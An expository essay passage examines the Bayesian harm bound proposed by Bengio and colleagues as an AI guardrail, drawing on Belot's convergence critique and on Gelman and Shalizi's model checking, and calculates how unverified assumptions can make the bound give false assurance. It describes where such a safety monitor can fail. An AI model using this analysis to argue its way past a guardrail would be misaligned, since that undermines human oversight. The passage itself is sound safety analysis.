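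Nielsen and Stewart (2019), in *Obligation, Permission, and Bayesian Orgulity*, think that this reply attacks conditions Belot never endorsed, and that a stronger version of his argument is available. They compare it with de Finetti's case against requiring *countable additivity*, the rule that, for an endless list of mutually exclusive events, the probability that one of them occurs is the sum of their probabilities. The convergence theorems assume this rule, so a Bayesian who does not accept it may consistently doubt that their opinions will converge on the truth. A designer who relies on the harm bound cannot easily do without the rule, because the bound's proof uses ordinary sums over a countable class of theories.

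Reserving some prior weight for "none of these theories" is not enough, because Bayes' rule requires the probability of the data under each hypothesis, and "none of these" does not specify one. A designer could give it a broad default forecast, but that would make it one more theory in the class, which could be wrong like the others.

Andrew Gelman and Cosma Shalizi (2013) recommend checking models from outside the posterior. They criticise the conventional picture of Bayesian inference, in which the probabilities of rival models rise and fall until one dominates. In practice, they argue, scientists derive predictions from a model, test them against data and change the model when it fails. The posterior is useful for reasoning within a model, but it cannot show that all the models under consideration are wrong. Posterior predictive checks and the test based on Ville's inequality both fit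 this account.

The best answer to the sceptic is that verification was never a sensible demand. Scientists rely on many models that have survived serious tests without being proved true. But they get to let their models fail and then improve them. A guardrail against rare catastrophes would have to be tested on smaller failures, and someone would have to argue that the same assumptions hold for the catastrophes.

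### What the bound is worth without verification

Bengio and colleagues (2026) present their results as conditional guarantees, which remain valid as theorems even if a premise is unverified. They reserve the words "theorem" and "proposition" for what follows deductively from their definitions and requirements, and use "claim" and "assumption" for the parts that rest on informal reasoning. They also tell readers who doubt their premise about training to rely on the limit result, which does not need it. Critics can then see exactly which premise to attack, and evidence against that premise counts directly against the safety case.

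Bengio and colleagues are more modest about their harm bound. They describe it as a "template" for thinking about variants in future work, and list six open problems between it and a working safeguard. They see it as part of a wider programme to build AI systems with quantitative safety guarantees, and say it remains open whether anyone can carry that programme out. On this view, the bound is a target for researchers to approximate, and it can be worth having even if nobody ever deploys a guardrail that satisfies its conditions. They have in mind a comparison with testing, which gives no guarantee when it finds nothing wrong.

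The harshest view is that such a bound gives false assurance. Nobody seems to have published this charge against the harm bound itself, but it is a natural extension of Belot's criticism, and a short calculation shows its force. Let $p$ be the probability, in the judgement of whoever runs the system, that the assumptions hold. Since the bound can fail with probability $\delta$ even then,

$$\Pr(\text{the bound fails}) \le (1-p) + p\,\delta$$

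With $p = 0.9$ and $\delta = 0.05$, this is 14.5 percent. Cutting $\delta$ to one in a million lowers it only to 10 percent and requires a much smaller $\alpha$, so the guardrail blocks many more actions. Raising $p$ to 0.99 while keeping $\delta$ at 0.05 lowers it to about 6 percent. A precise $\delta$ can therefore be misleading, because most of the uncertainty is in $p$, which the theorem does not provide and people can only estimate by judgement.

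The same problem affects individual decisions. Suppose a guardrail calculates that an action has at most a 0.001 chance of causing harm. If the assumptions have a one in ten chance of being false, and the chance of harm would then be 0.5, the overall chance of harm is about 0.05, fifty times the calculated limit.

The harm from a bound that is too low depends on how people use it. If the guardrail can only block actions that the existing safeguards would have allowed, and people keep those safeguards, they are no less protected than before. If a low bound leads them to remove a safeguard or approve an action they would otherwise have refused, they may be worse off than with no bound.
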